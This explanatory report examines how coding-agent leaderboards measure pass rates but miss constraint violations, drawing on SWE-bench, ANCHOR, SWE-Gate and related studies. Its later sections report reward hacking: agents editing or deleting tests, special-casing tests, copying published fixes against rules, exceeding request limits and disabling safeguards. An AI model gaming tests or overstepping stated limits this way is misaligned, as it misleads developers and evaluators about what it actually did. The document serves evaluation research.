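# Task Success and Constraint Compliance in Comparisons of Coding Agents

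## What does a coding-agent leaderboard compare?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, combines a language model with software that lets the model read, edit and run code. A programmer gives it a task in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and the agent works on the repository (the project's source files and their history) and then proposes a change. Companies and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks, and publish the results as leaderboards. The headline figure is usually the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's final code passes functional tests, which run the code and check what it does.

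Programmers tend to give a coding agent constraints as well as a task, such as leaving some files alone, keeping an interface unchanged, or reproducing a bug before fixing it. An agent can ignore all of these and still pass the tests, so one with a high pass rate may violate many constraints. How many violations go undetected depends on exactly what the pass rate includes.

### The model and the framework around it

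A coding agent combines a language model, which on its own only produces text, with an agent framework, which many sources call a harness or scaffold. The framework consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the task), the tools, the handling of context and the rules for stopping. The language model that a framework runs on is its backbone model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the framework and the model interact in OpenAI's Codex. The framework assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the framework runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This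 repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in.

Such a run produces edited code and a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, commands and edits. Bolin describes the edited code as the primary output in many cases.

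A leaderboard row describes an agent framework paired with a model. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026), a benchmark of 199 tasks on one tensor computation library, defines an agent as a published command-line framework together with a model, and ranks seven such pairs. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has the same rule in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*: "Each public row is an agent variant, not a model". In that index, even a different reasoning setting gets its own row.

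GPT-5.5 appears three times on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), each time in a different framework. It scores 82.6% (19th place) in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal framework whose only tool is a command line, 76.4% (37th) in Codex, and 76.2% (41st) in Factory. Some of that gap may be chance variation between runs. Still, Vats and Golev object in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that public leaderboards rank mainly by model and treat the framework as if it were constant. The official SWE-bench site has a full leaderboard for systems of any design, including some that make several attempts and review them, and a restricted one on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent.

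### From a bug report to a pass

SWE-bench, the benchmark behind both of those leaderboards, shows how test-based scoring works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built 2,294 tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request (a proposed code change) that the project's maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that also changed the project's tests. They separated the human fix from the test changes, then ran the tests with and without the fix and sorted the results into two groups:

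- Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it. These check whether the bug is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. These check whether existing behaviour has survived.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. SWE-bench Verified, which the Vals AI ranking uses, is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. Annotators expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of these tasks (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the human fix or the accompanying test changes.

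Once the agent has finished, a scoring program takes its patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove. Jimenez and colleagues specify the procedure:

1. Restore the repository to its state before the fix and install it.
2. Apply the human-written test changes.
3. Apply the agent's patch. If this fails, try to repair the patch's formatting, and give the attempt zero if it still does not apply.
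4. Run the relevant test files and compare the results with the two lists.

The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failed one. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that, under this rule, a partial bug fix, a fix that breaks something else and no valid patch at all are equally unsuccessful. The pass rate is the number of resolved tasks divided by the total number of tasks.

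This procedure misses a good deal, including some ordinary behaviour of the code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the scoring program runs only the test files that the original pull request modified, so a patch can break something that the project's other tests would have caught. A benchmark can detect such breakage by running the full test suite, as Yan and Kjolstad do with their library's.

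Running more tests does not help with the rest, though. The scoring program does not count the files the agent changed, compare the installed packages before and after, or read the agent's closing message. Above all, it has no access to the trajectory, because it receives only the patch. An agent that diagnoses a bug carefully therefore gets the same score as one that stumbles on the same fix after running several forbidden commands.

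Some newer leaderboards include further checks. As of November 2026, one of the three components of the Artificial Analysis index grades whether a maintainer would merge the change. An attempt that fails a "blocking" check scores zero, and any other attempt scores between 70% and 100%. Automated reviewers also search trajectories for cheating, such as fetching the published solution, but this search enforces the benchmark's rules rather than a programmer's instructions.

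What the tests leave out matters more as pass rates approach 100%. The top three agents on the Vals AI leaderboard score 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the first-place agent fixed four more bugs than the third-place agent. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

### Constraints and violations

A constraint is a requirement on the solution, or on how the agent reaches it, beyond the behaviour that the task asks for. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark with a separate test for each constraint, uses nearly the same definition. It includes two reference patches for every task. One passes the functional test but breaks the constraint, which shows that the constraint adds something to the functional requirement. The other passes both tests, which shows that the task can be solved within the constraint.

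A violation is a breach of a constraint that applied to the task. Many constraints apply only under certain conditions. For example, an agent may be told to ask for confirmation before changing a public function's signature (its name and the arguments it accepts). If it never changes a signature, it hasn't violated the instruction, but it also hasn't shown that it would have asked.

Whether a violation also counts as an ordinary failure depends partly on the tests. Suppose the programmer says to preserve a public function and the agent renames it. If a pass-to-pass test calls the function by its old name, the test fails and so does the attempt. If no test calls it, the attempt passes, and the violation is recorded only if someone checks for it.

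*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sorts the requirements that developers place on coding agents into 78 types. Its benchmark adds 2,836 constraints to 358 repository tasks. The examples below follow the paper's.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Where a breach is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Change files only in the parser's folder | Final code |
| Interface | Keep the existing web address and response format | Final code |
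| Dependencies | Add no third-party package | Final code |
| Order of steps | Reproduce the bug before attempting a fix | Trajectory |
| Tools | Search with the program `rg` instead of `grep` | Trajectory |
| Honest reporting | Do not claim to have run a command that never ran | Trajectory, including the final message |

A reviewer who has only the patch can, in principle, check constraints on scope, interfaces and dependencies. The patch does not reliably show the order of the agent's steps, its choice of search tool or whether its report was honest. Zhu and colleagues' three categories for tools, workflow and reporting contain 1,114 of their 2,836 constraints, about two fifths, and most of these need evidence from outside the patch. For constraints on testing, a reviewer can see a new regression test in the patch but needs the trajectory to tell whether the agent ran it.

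An agent's steps can matter even when the resulting code is the same, because outside a benchmark there are no hidden tests to certify the fix. Zhu and colleagues argue that a reviewer who can't see the bug being reproduced, or which commands the agent ran, lacks evidence about how the agent diagnosed the problem and validated the repair. A false report is worse than a missing one, because the reviewer may skip a check that nobody has done. Some constraints matter less, and the choice between two search programs probably makes little difference to most people.

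The programmer states all the constraints in the table as part of the task. Projects also have unstated conventions, such as adding a line to the changelog with every bug fix. A maintainer might send back a patch without that line even though the requirement wasn't in the issue. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark built around this kind of judgement. More than 20 open-source maintainers defined what makes a change mergeable in their own repositories, including its scope, style and fit with the codebase's standards. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades changes using both held-out tests and a rubric that the maintainers wrote.

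Breaking an unstated convention is weaker evidence against an agent than ignoring an explicit instruction, because the agent may have had no way of knowing the convention, though the surrounding code may also have made it obvious. SWE-bench tasks consist of an issue and a repository, with few explicit limits on how to do the work, so most of a reviewer's objections to a passing patch would likely concern unstated conventions. Measuring whether agents follow explicit instructions requires tasks that include them, which *ANCHOR* and *SWE-Gate* provide.

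### Four outcomes of an attempt

Suppose a function in the file `dates.py` crashes when it receives an empty string. The programmer asks the agent to make it return an empty result instead, with the constraint that the agent change no other file. One hidden test calls the function with an empty string, and several others check that ordinary dates still work. An attempt can end in four ways.

| | Constraint kept | Constraint broken |
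|---|---|---|
| **All tests pass** | Clean pass: the agent adds a two-line check to `dates.py` | Violating pass: the agent adds the same check and also tidies up `utils.py` |
| **At least one test fails** | Clean failure: the agent edits only `dates.py`, but the empty string still causes a crash | Violating failure: the agent edits `utils.py`, and the empty string still causes a crash |

The pass rate is the share of all tasks that fall in the top row, counting clean and violating passes together. It doesn't show how many passes are in each column.

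Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode, an open-source agent framework, on their 358 tasks. It solved 134 of them (37.4%), but broke at least one constraint in about seven in eight of those passes. They reported how often it satisfied every item on a task's checklist, separately for solved and failed tasks. Converting their percentages to counts gives 16 clean passes, 118 violating passes, 28 clean failures and 196 violating failures.

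This count is strict because a task has nearly ten checklist items on average, and missing one makes an attempt "violating", whether the agent changed a public interface or left one line out of its report. The checklist also penalises an agent for giving up a lower-priority requirement to meet a higher-priority one, even when the instructions called for that. So not all 118 violating passes are unusable patches. Clean failures also need careful interpretation, since an agent that gives up without editing anything satisfies every prohibition. Still, the pass rate would not show even an extreme difference in compliance, since an agent with 118 clean passes and 16 violating ones would also have scored 37.4%.

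## How can a patch pass every test and still break a constraint?

Many patches can pass the same functional tests. In the `dates.py` example, the two-line check passes them with or without the forbidden edit to `utils.py`, and a rewrite of the whole function could pass too.

Let F be the set of patches that pass the functional tests and C the set that satisfy the constraint. Clean passes are in both sets, and violating passes are in F but not in C. Adding functional tests can shrink F, but it removes violating passes only if the new tests happen to check what the constraint requires.

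### A change that worked but broke an interface

*SWE-Gate* illustrates this with a pull request to Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against a structure the programmer declares (a model) and converts it back into plain output. Pydantic 2.12 added an option, `exclude_if`, that leaves a field out of the output when a condition holds. For example, a programmer can leave out a transaction's value when it is zero. The pull request extended `exclude_if` to extra fields, which appear in the data but not in the model.

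The contributor's first version worked as intended, but it introduced a new form of core schema. According to Pydantic's *Architecture*, a core schema is a Python dictionary that describes how to validate and output data. It carries this information from the package where programmers define their models to the package that processes the data. A reviewer objected that changing this public interface would be a breaking change, meaning existing code might stop working. The reviewer suggested a new parameter, `extras_ser_exclude_if`, and the contributor adopted it.

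A patch for this feature can pass the functional test by removing the right extra fields from the output, yet fail a separate compatibility test because it breaks code written for the old schema.

An agent would not have learned of this constraint from Pydantic's written rules. The project's *Version Policy* lists the contents of core schemas among the things that may change in a minor release without counting as a breaking change. An agent that had read the policy could reasonably have submitted something like the contributor's first version.

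### How SWE-Gate builds a task

*SWE-Gate* started from merged pull requests in mature Python projects, along with their review comments, linked issues and code changes. A language model split the comments into individual requests, keeping only what a reviewer had explicitly asked for. Filters then removed requests that tests could not verify, such as those about formatting, naming or documentation. For each remaining request, a language model had to describe a plausible fix that would resolve the issue but violate the request. *SWE-Gate* dropped requests for which no such fix existed.

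The original bugs have public fixes that a model may have memorised, so an agent searched a different repository for a place where a similar bug could occur and the same requirement would make sense, and inserted the bug there. The agent also wrote the issue, the two tests and the two reference patches.

One of the resulting tasks concerns code that exports tables to the file format of Stata, a statistics program. To resolve the issue, a patch must make the code raise an explicit error for unsupported data types, which it currently accepts silently. The constraint is that the error message must name the unsupported type. The functional test exports a column of complex numbers and checks that this raises an error. The constraint test also checks that the message contains the type's name, `complex128`. A patch that raises an error reading "unsupported type" would pass only the functional test.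 Someone exporting a table with 200 columns would want to know which type caused the problem.

Before accepting a task, the developers ran the tests on four versions of the code and required these results:

| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original repository | Pass | No requirement |
| Repository with the inserted bug | Fail | No requirement |
| Bug plus the non-compliant patch | Pass | Fail |
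| Bug plus the gold patch | Pass | Pass |

The first two rows show that the functional test detects the bug. The last two show that the non-compliant patch breaks only the constraint and that the gold patch meets both requirements. A patch can therefore pass the test and still break the constraint, even though meeting both is possible.

This validation matrix shows that a patch can pass the functional test and break the constraint, but it includes no patch that fails the test and satisfies the constraint. Such a patch is nearly impossible in the Stata task, because an error message can't include the type's name unless the code raises an error. The benchmark is therefore well suited to measuring compliance among passing patches, but it provides little evidence about whether failed attempts followed their constraints.

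Candidates that passed the matrix were then checked by a language model for defects, such as a constraint that merely restates the issue or a test that enforces something the description leaves out. The developers then inspected the remaining tasks by hand, which left 303 tasks in 75 repositories.

### Results for four models

The developers ran four models in mini-SWE-agent and gave each model one attempt per task, with a limit of 100 steps. Each agent received the issue and the constraint in ordinary language. Scoring followed the SWE-bench procedure, except that the scoring program discarded any changes to the benchmark's test files and ran the constraint tests as well as the functional tests.

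The joint success rate is the share of all tasks in which the patch passes every test and keeps the constraint. Conditional compliance is the share of passing patches that keep the constraint. *SWE-Gate* treats the joint success rate as its main measure. The table lists the share of passing patches that broke the constraint, which is 100% minus conditional compliance.

| Model | Pass rate | Clean passes | Violating passes | Violating share of passes | Joint success rate |
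|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 160 | 67 | 29.5% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | 130 | 72 | 35.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 120 | 67 | 35.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 13 | 15 | 53.6% | 4.3% |

Together, the agents passed the functional tests 644 times, and in 221 of those cases (34.3%) the patch broke the constraint. Each agent was given the constraint, so none of these violations came from failing to guess an unstated convention.

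GPT-5.5 has the highest pass rate and the lowest share of violating passes. Even so, it produced 67 violating passes, while GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest of the four, produced only 15. The number and the share diverge because the number also depends on how often the agent passes at all:

violating passes = tasks × pass rate × violating share of passes

GPT-5.5 had about 67 violating passes (303 × 0.749 × 0.295), and GPT-4o-mini had about 15 (303 × 0.092 × 0.536). GPT-5.5 passed roughly eight times as many tasks, and its violating share was a little over half as large, so it had about 4.5 times as many violating passes. To match GPT-4o-mini's 15, it would have had to break the constraint in fewer than 7% of its passes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the most violating passes of all for the same reason. Its violating share is almost identical to GPT-5.4-mini's, but it passed 15 more tasks.

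The share of passing patches that break the constraint is useful to a reviewer with a passing patch, because it gives the chance that this patch breaks it. The number of such patches also matters to a project that merges whatever passes the tests, because that is how many non-compliant changes will enter its code. But the number is a poor way to rank agents, since an agent that never fixed anything would have no violating passes. GPT-4o-mini has few mainly because it failed 275 of the 303 tasks.

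Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, found a similar gap on real issues. They extracted design constraints from past code reviews, linked them to issues in existing benchmarks, and had three language models vote on whether each patch complied. They compared four models, all running in SWE-agent, on issues from SWE-bench Pro, which involves larger changes than SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest pass rate, produced patches that passed the tests but did not satisfy the constraints on 8.7% of all tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest pass rate, the figure was 20.2%. Such patches made up about 65% of Gemini's passes and 47% of Claude's. These figures somewhat overstate violations because they include patches to which none of the constraints applied.

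### Giving and withholding the constraint

*SWE-Gate* ran every model a second time without the written constraint to measure how much it helps. The tasks, the framework and the hidden tests stayed the same. The table below converts the paper's percentages to counts. Each cell gives the result without the constraint first, then the result with it.

| Model | All passes | Clean passes | Violating passes |
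|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 229 → 227 | 125 → 160 | 104 → 67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 212 → 202 | 115 → 130 | 97 → 72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 217 → 187 | 110 → 120 | 107 → 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 → 28 | 10 → 13 | 38 → 15 |
| Total | 706 → 644 | 360 → 423 | 346 → 221 |

About half of the passing patches satisfied the constraint even when the agent had never seen it. Perhaps the agent picked up the right approach from the surrounding code, or the most natural fix also complied. So a clean pass in the main experiment isn't always evidence that the agent followed an instruction.

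Giving the models the constraint raised the joint success rate for all four, by between 1.0 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini) and 11.5 points (GPT-5.5). It also lowered every model's pass rate, by between 0.7 points (GPT-5.5) and 9.9 points (GPT-5.4-mini). Across the four models, passes that violated the constraint fell by 125, but passes that complied rose by only 63, and failures rose by 62. These are net changes, so they don't show how results changed on individual tasks.

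The split varies a lot between models. When told about the constraint, GPT-5.5 had 37 fewer violating passes and 35 more clean ones, a net loss of 2 passes. GPT-5.4-mini had 40 fewer violating passes but only 10 more clean ones, a net loss of 30. On a leaderboard that reports only pass rates, telling GPT-5.4-mini about the constraint would look like a mistake.

One explanation in *SWE-Gate* is that an additional requirement makes the repair more complex and may steer the agent away from a simpler patch that would have passed. Some of the lost passes may also have depended on breaking the constraint. Yu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they gave agents the relevant design constraints and asked them to revise their first patches. The share of patches with a violation fell for every model (from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5), but the pass rate also fell for every model except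 GPT-5.

When the constraint is withheld, GPT-5.4-mini has a higher pass rate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (71.6% against 70.0%) but a lower joint success rate (36.3% against 38.0%), so the two measures rank the models differently. The ranking reverses whenever the agent with the lower pass rate has a relative advantage in conditional compliance that is larger than the other agent's relative advantage in pass rate. Here those advantages are about 7% and 2%.

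Both gaps amount to just five tasks, though, and each model had only one run per condition, so a second run could easily undo the reversal. To measure how much scores vary by chance, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified ten times each, with nothing changed between runs. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They used older open-weight models, so the exact range may not carry over. But SWE-Gate has 303 tasks to SWE-bench Verified's 500, which should make its scores noisier, other things being equal.

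Chance could also explain the smaller effects of giving the constraint, such as GPT-5.5's two lost passes and GPT-4o-mini's three additional clean ones. GPT-5.4-mini's 9.9-point drop in pass rate and GPT-5.5's 11.5-point gain in joint success are harder to attribute to chance, since both exceed the largest gap Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs.

When the agents do receive the constraint, the four models rank in the same order by pass rate and by joint success rate. So SWE-Gate provides strong evidence that the pass rate overstates how often agents meet the full requirements, but only weak evidence that it ranks them wrongly.

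### Which constraints are hardest?

*SWE-Gate* also breaks down the results by type of constraint. GPT-4o-mini passed too few tasks for this to be informative, but the other three models had trouble with similar types:

- **Scope generalisation** requires the fix to cover more than the case in the bug report. Conditional compliance was between 46% and 63%.
- **Lifecycle cleanup** concerns the handling of resources, such as open files, from creation to release. Compliance was between 54% and 63%.
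- **Encoding, escaping and quoting** concerns the treatment of special characters. Compliance was between 51% and 68%.

The models did better at preserving the order of arguments (75% to 80%) and at distinguishing a missing value from an empty one (74% to 82%).

GPT-5.5 had its three highest pass rates on the three difficult types: 87% for scope generalisation, 84% for lifecycle cleanup and 81% for encoding. This is probably because a small local change often fixes the reported case. The agent finds that change easily and the functional test passes, but the related cases that the constraint covers stay broken.

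These comparisons are rough because a task can belong to several categories and some categories are small. The percentages for lifecycle cleanup are consistent with a group of only 19 tasks, in which one patch changes a model's compliance rate by six to eight percentage points.

### What synthetic tasks leave uncertain

The 34.3% figure doesn't estimate how often agents break constraints in ordinary programming, because *SWE-Gate* includes only tasks in which a plausible fix could violate the constraint. Many real constraints are harder to break by accident. On the other hand, each of the 303 tasks has only one constraint, while a real change may have to satisfy many. The benchmark also leaves out constraints that developers can't express as a test, and it covers only Python. Language models wrote the tasks and did much of the screening, so the tasks may share quirks that the human inspectors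 missed.

A real case from Django, a web framework, supports the basic mechanism. Yu and colleagues describe an issue with duplicate results from a database. A developer fixed it by adding a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates. The patch passed all the tests and the maintainers accepted it, but they later reverted it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, one of the databases that Django applications use. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years before the developers settled on a different approach. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and passed every SWE-bench test. Arguably this is an ordinary bug that the tests missed rather than a broken constraint, but the two are often hard to tell apart in real issues.

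The same ambiguity affects the largest human check on passing patches, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-generated patches without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

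Some of these rejections concerned code quality, including breaches of the project's standards, which are close to what SWE-Gate measures. In other cases the maintainers thought the patch didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so the rejection rate is not a violation rate. It may also be out of date, since the agents were from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike most human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

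## When does breaking a constraint raise the score?

Some violations, such as the edit to `utils.py` in the `dates.py` example, don't affect whether an agent passes. Others make passing less likely, for example by breaking a function that a test calls. A violation can also be the reason an agent passes. Suppose the agent can see the tests but has been told not to change them. If it can't fix the crash, it can still pass by deleting the test that exposes the crash.

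Researchers call this last behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Only violations of this kind raise the pass rate. Identifying them requires estimating what the same agent would have scored if the violation had been impossible.

### Tasks that only a violation can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. A language model altered the tests of existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, so that they contradict the written task. In one example, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test expects 3. The agent is instructed to put the specification first, report flawed tests and not edit them. An agent that follows these instructions will fail, so the pass rate measures how often agents violate them, and the ideal score is 0%.

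GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, and o3 on 39%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a test and returned a special answer. On simpler, single-file problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on these simpler problems. In a version with two contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by replacing loose instructions with an order to stop and report flawed tests. On the equivalent SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced the rate from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

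The 76% figure applies to an agent that can see and edit the tests, has up to ten submissions and has no honest way to pass. Ordinary SWE-bench scoring hides the tests, so the figure doesn't estimate how many leaderboard passes are dishonest.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave newer models programming problems with a similar faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, and none running Claude Opus 5.5 did. The set-ups differ too much for these results to measure a decline since 2025. Vaid also found that 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

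### Looking up the published fix

An agent can usually solve ordinary benchmark tasks honestly, but many of these tasks, including those in SWE-bench, have a published fix. An agent with access to the internet or the repository's later history may be able to find and copy that fix.

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, measured how much this raises scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared standard conditions with a strict environment that removed the repository's history and blocked internet access except for package downloads. On SWE-bench Pro, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0% in the strict environment, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

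Jain also tested 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The table shows five of them, with ranks worked out from the scores.

| Model (reasoning setting) | Standard | Strict | Drop in points | Rank among 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 1st → 1st |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 9th → 18th |
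| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 | 10th → 11th |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | 11th → 13th |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | 15th → 8th |

Many of the scores are close together, so the exact ranks could easily change. Still, Composer fell from the middle of the list to the bottom. Jain acknowledges that Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and writes that its standard score "mixed coding ability with access to known fixes". Cursor doesn't treat that score as reliable. The admission is credible because it concerns Cursor's own product, although Cursor also has a private benchmark that it prefers.

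Before building the strict environment, Jain used an automated auditor to read 731 of Opus 4.8's SWE-bench Pro trajectories. It found that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful ones. In the strict environment, the score fell to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if all of those passes had depended on retrieval. The agent had retrieved the fix in roughly 400 passes, but blocking retrieval reduced the number of passes by only about 100 on net. So it could probably have fixed most of those 400 bugs without retrieving the fix.

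*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved 237 of those tasks again and failed the other 114, about a third. Some of those failures may have been due to chance, so a third is probably an overestimate of the share that it could solve only by copying.

Outside a benchmark, a programmer might be delighted if the agent found an existing fix. Jain notes that some evaluations should allow this, so copying a fix breaks a constraint only where the rules exclude it. Stating a rule doesn't always stop agents from breaking it. *ProgramBench* (2026) had agents rebuild programs from scratch with internet access, but told them not to cheat. Language-model judges still flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code.

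### Removing unearned passes

Another way to correct a score is to keep the original runs and remove the passes that the agent didn't earn. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks and sorted them into three categories:

- **Legitimate:** the solution reflects the ability that the task is meant to measure. This is the default.
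- **Unearned:** the solution doesn't reflect that ability, but there isn't enough evidence of deliberate exploitation. In one case, the agent put its new tests in the wrong file and still received credit.
- **Unearned violation:** the trajectory shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade.

A program first searched each trajectory for warning signs, such as access to the repository's history. A language model then gave a verdict, a second looked for evidence against that verdict, and a third settled any disagreement.

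Luo and colleagues report violation rates but not corrected scores, which can be calculated from their counts. The table covers the SWE-bench Pro models that had one attempt per task. The last column counts every unearned pass as a failure.

| Model | Tasks | Passes | Violations | Other unearned passes | Pass rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 74.3% | 18.6% |
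| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 100% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 100% | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92.3% | 88.5% |

By pass rate alone, Fable 5.1 looks worse than Fable 5, and GPT-6 Astra looks worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The correction reverses both comparisons. In the matched comparison, Fable 5 passed 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 failed, but Fable 5 violated a constraint on 12 of them.

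These figures need some caution because access to the internet and to repository history varied between the groups of runs. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the newer models' lower violation rates to better alignment. The sample also seems to have favoured tasks that earlier models could pass, given the two 100% pass rates. On the other four benchmarks, no model had violations on more than 13% of the matched tasks.

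Subtracting unearned passes also lowers the score more than rerunning the agent with the shortcut blocked. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, subtraction would give about 32%, while the rerun gave 73.0%. Subtraction estimates how often the agent solved the task itself, while the rerun estimates how often it could have done so without the shortcut.

Faulty tests probably made shortcuts more valuable. Dan and colleagues reviewed the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks and classified 141 as having tests that required something the instructions never mentioned. One test required the application name "Sample", while a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". An honest agent would have to guess which name to use, unlike an agent that had read the published fix. Some of these tasks were, in effect, accidental versions of ImpossibleBench tasks.

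Dan and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks and blocked internet access. Fable 5.1 then passed 99.1% of the 642 remaining tasks. This shows that a model can score very highly without looking up the answers, although the result isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 51.4% on the 70-task sample.

### Training and penalties

The same incentive can affect how a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested what happens when breaking a constraint earns more reward than any compliant strategy.

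Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on simulated workflows. In one, the agent completes computing jobs using a local machine and an external service. The instructions limit how many requests it may send to the service, but nothing enforces the limit. The agent can finish the basic task within the limit, but extra requests let it complete more work and so earn more reward. Shen calls a violation profitable if it earns more reward than the best compliant strategy could.

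One version of the model was trained on task reward alone, while another lost one point of reward whenever its history contained a violation. Each figure below comes from 48 attempts.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, strict limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Task completed without any violation, strict limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
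| Real work, strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Real work, raised limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on task reward alone made the model more productive even under a raised limit that allowed the extra requests, so it had become more capable as well as more willing to break the rule. Measuring only the amount of work would have shown an improvement in both conditions. In a different workflow, where the reward depended on a validation report, the score rose while the repair work got worse.

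Even when tasks with this conflict made up only a quarter of the training mix, the model committed score-raising violations in 97.9% of attempts on the computing task after 128 updates.

Shen also works out how large a penalty has to be. Let V_c be the highest reward available within the constraint, V_s the highest available by breaking it, and λ the penalty. Compliance pays better when

λ > V_s − V_c

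If the best compliant strategy earns 0.7 and the best violation earns 0.9, any penalty above 0.2 makes compliance score higher, provided every violation is caught. If the checker catches only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to exceed 0.8 for compliance to score higher on average. Applying the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules only partly reversed the behaviour. Shen didn't test whether larger models respond the same way.

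A benchmark can also penalise violations in its scores. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, asked agents to speed up applications made of several connected services. The score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of a deliberately introduced slowdown that the agent removes. Agents may not add hardware or disable safeguards such as logging and security checks. A run that breaks these rules scores zero, even if it makes the application faster.

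Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three agent frameworks, running each combination three times on each of 65 tasks. Of the 1,755 runs, 150 (8.5%) scored zero because of a violation. The paper's percentages convert to 79 of 585 runs for Qwen3.7-Max, 57 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 14 for GLM-5.2. They found that the types of failure differed less between frameworks than between models.

The application mattered even more, since two of the seven applications accounted for 138 of the 150 violations. In one of them, most violations came from agents removing artificial delays, which they may have mistaken for part of the problem.

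The zero-score rule may have affected the ranking. GLM averaged 3.4 points more than Qwen across the frameworks. If the violating runs had kept their scores instead of getting zero, and those scores had averaged more than about 31, Qwen would have ranked above GLM.

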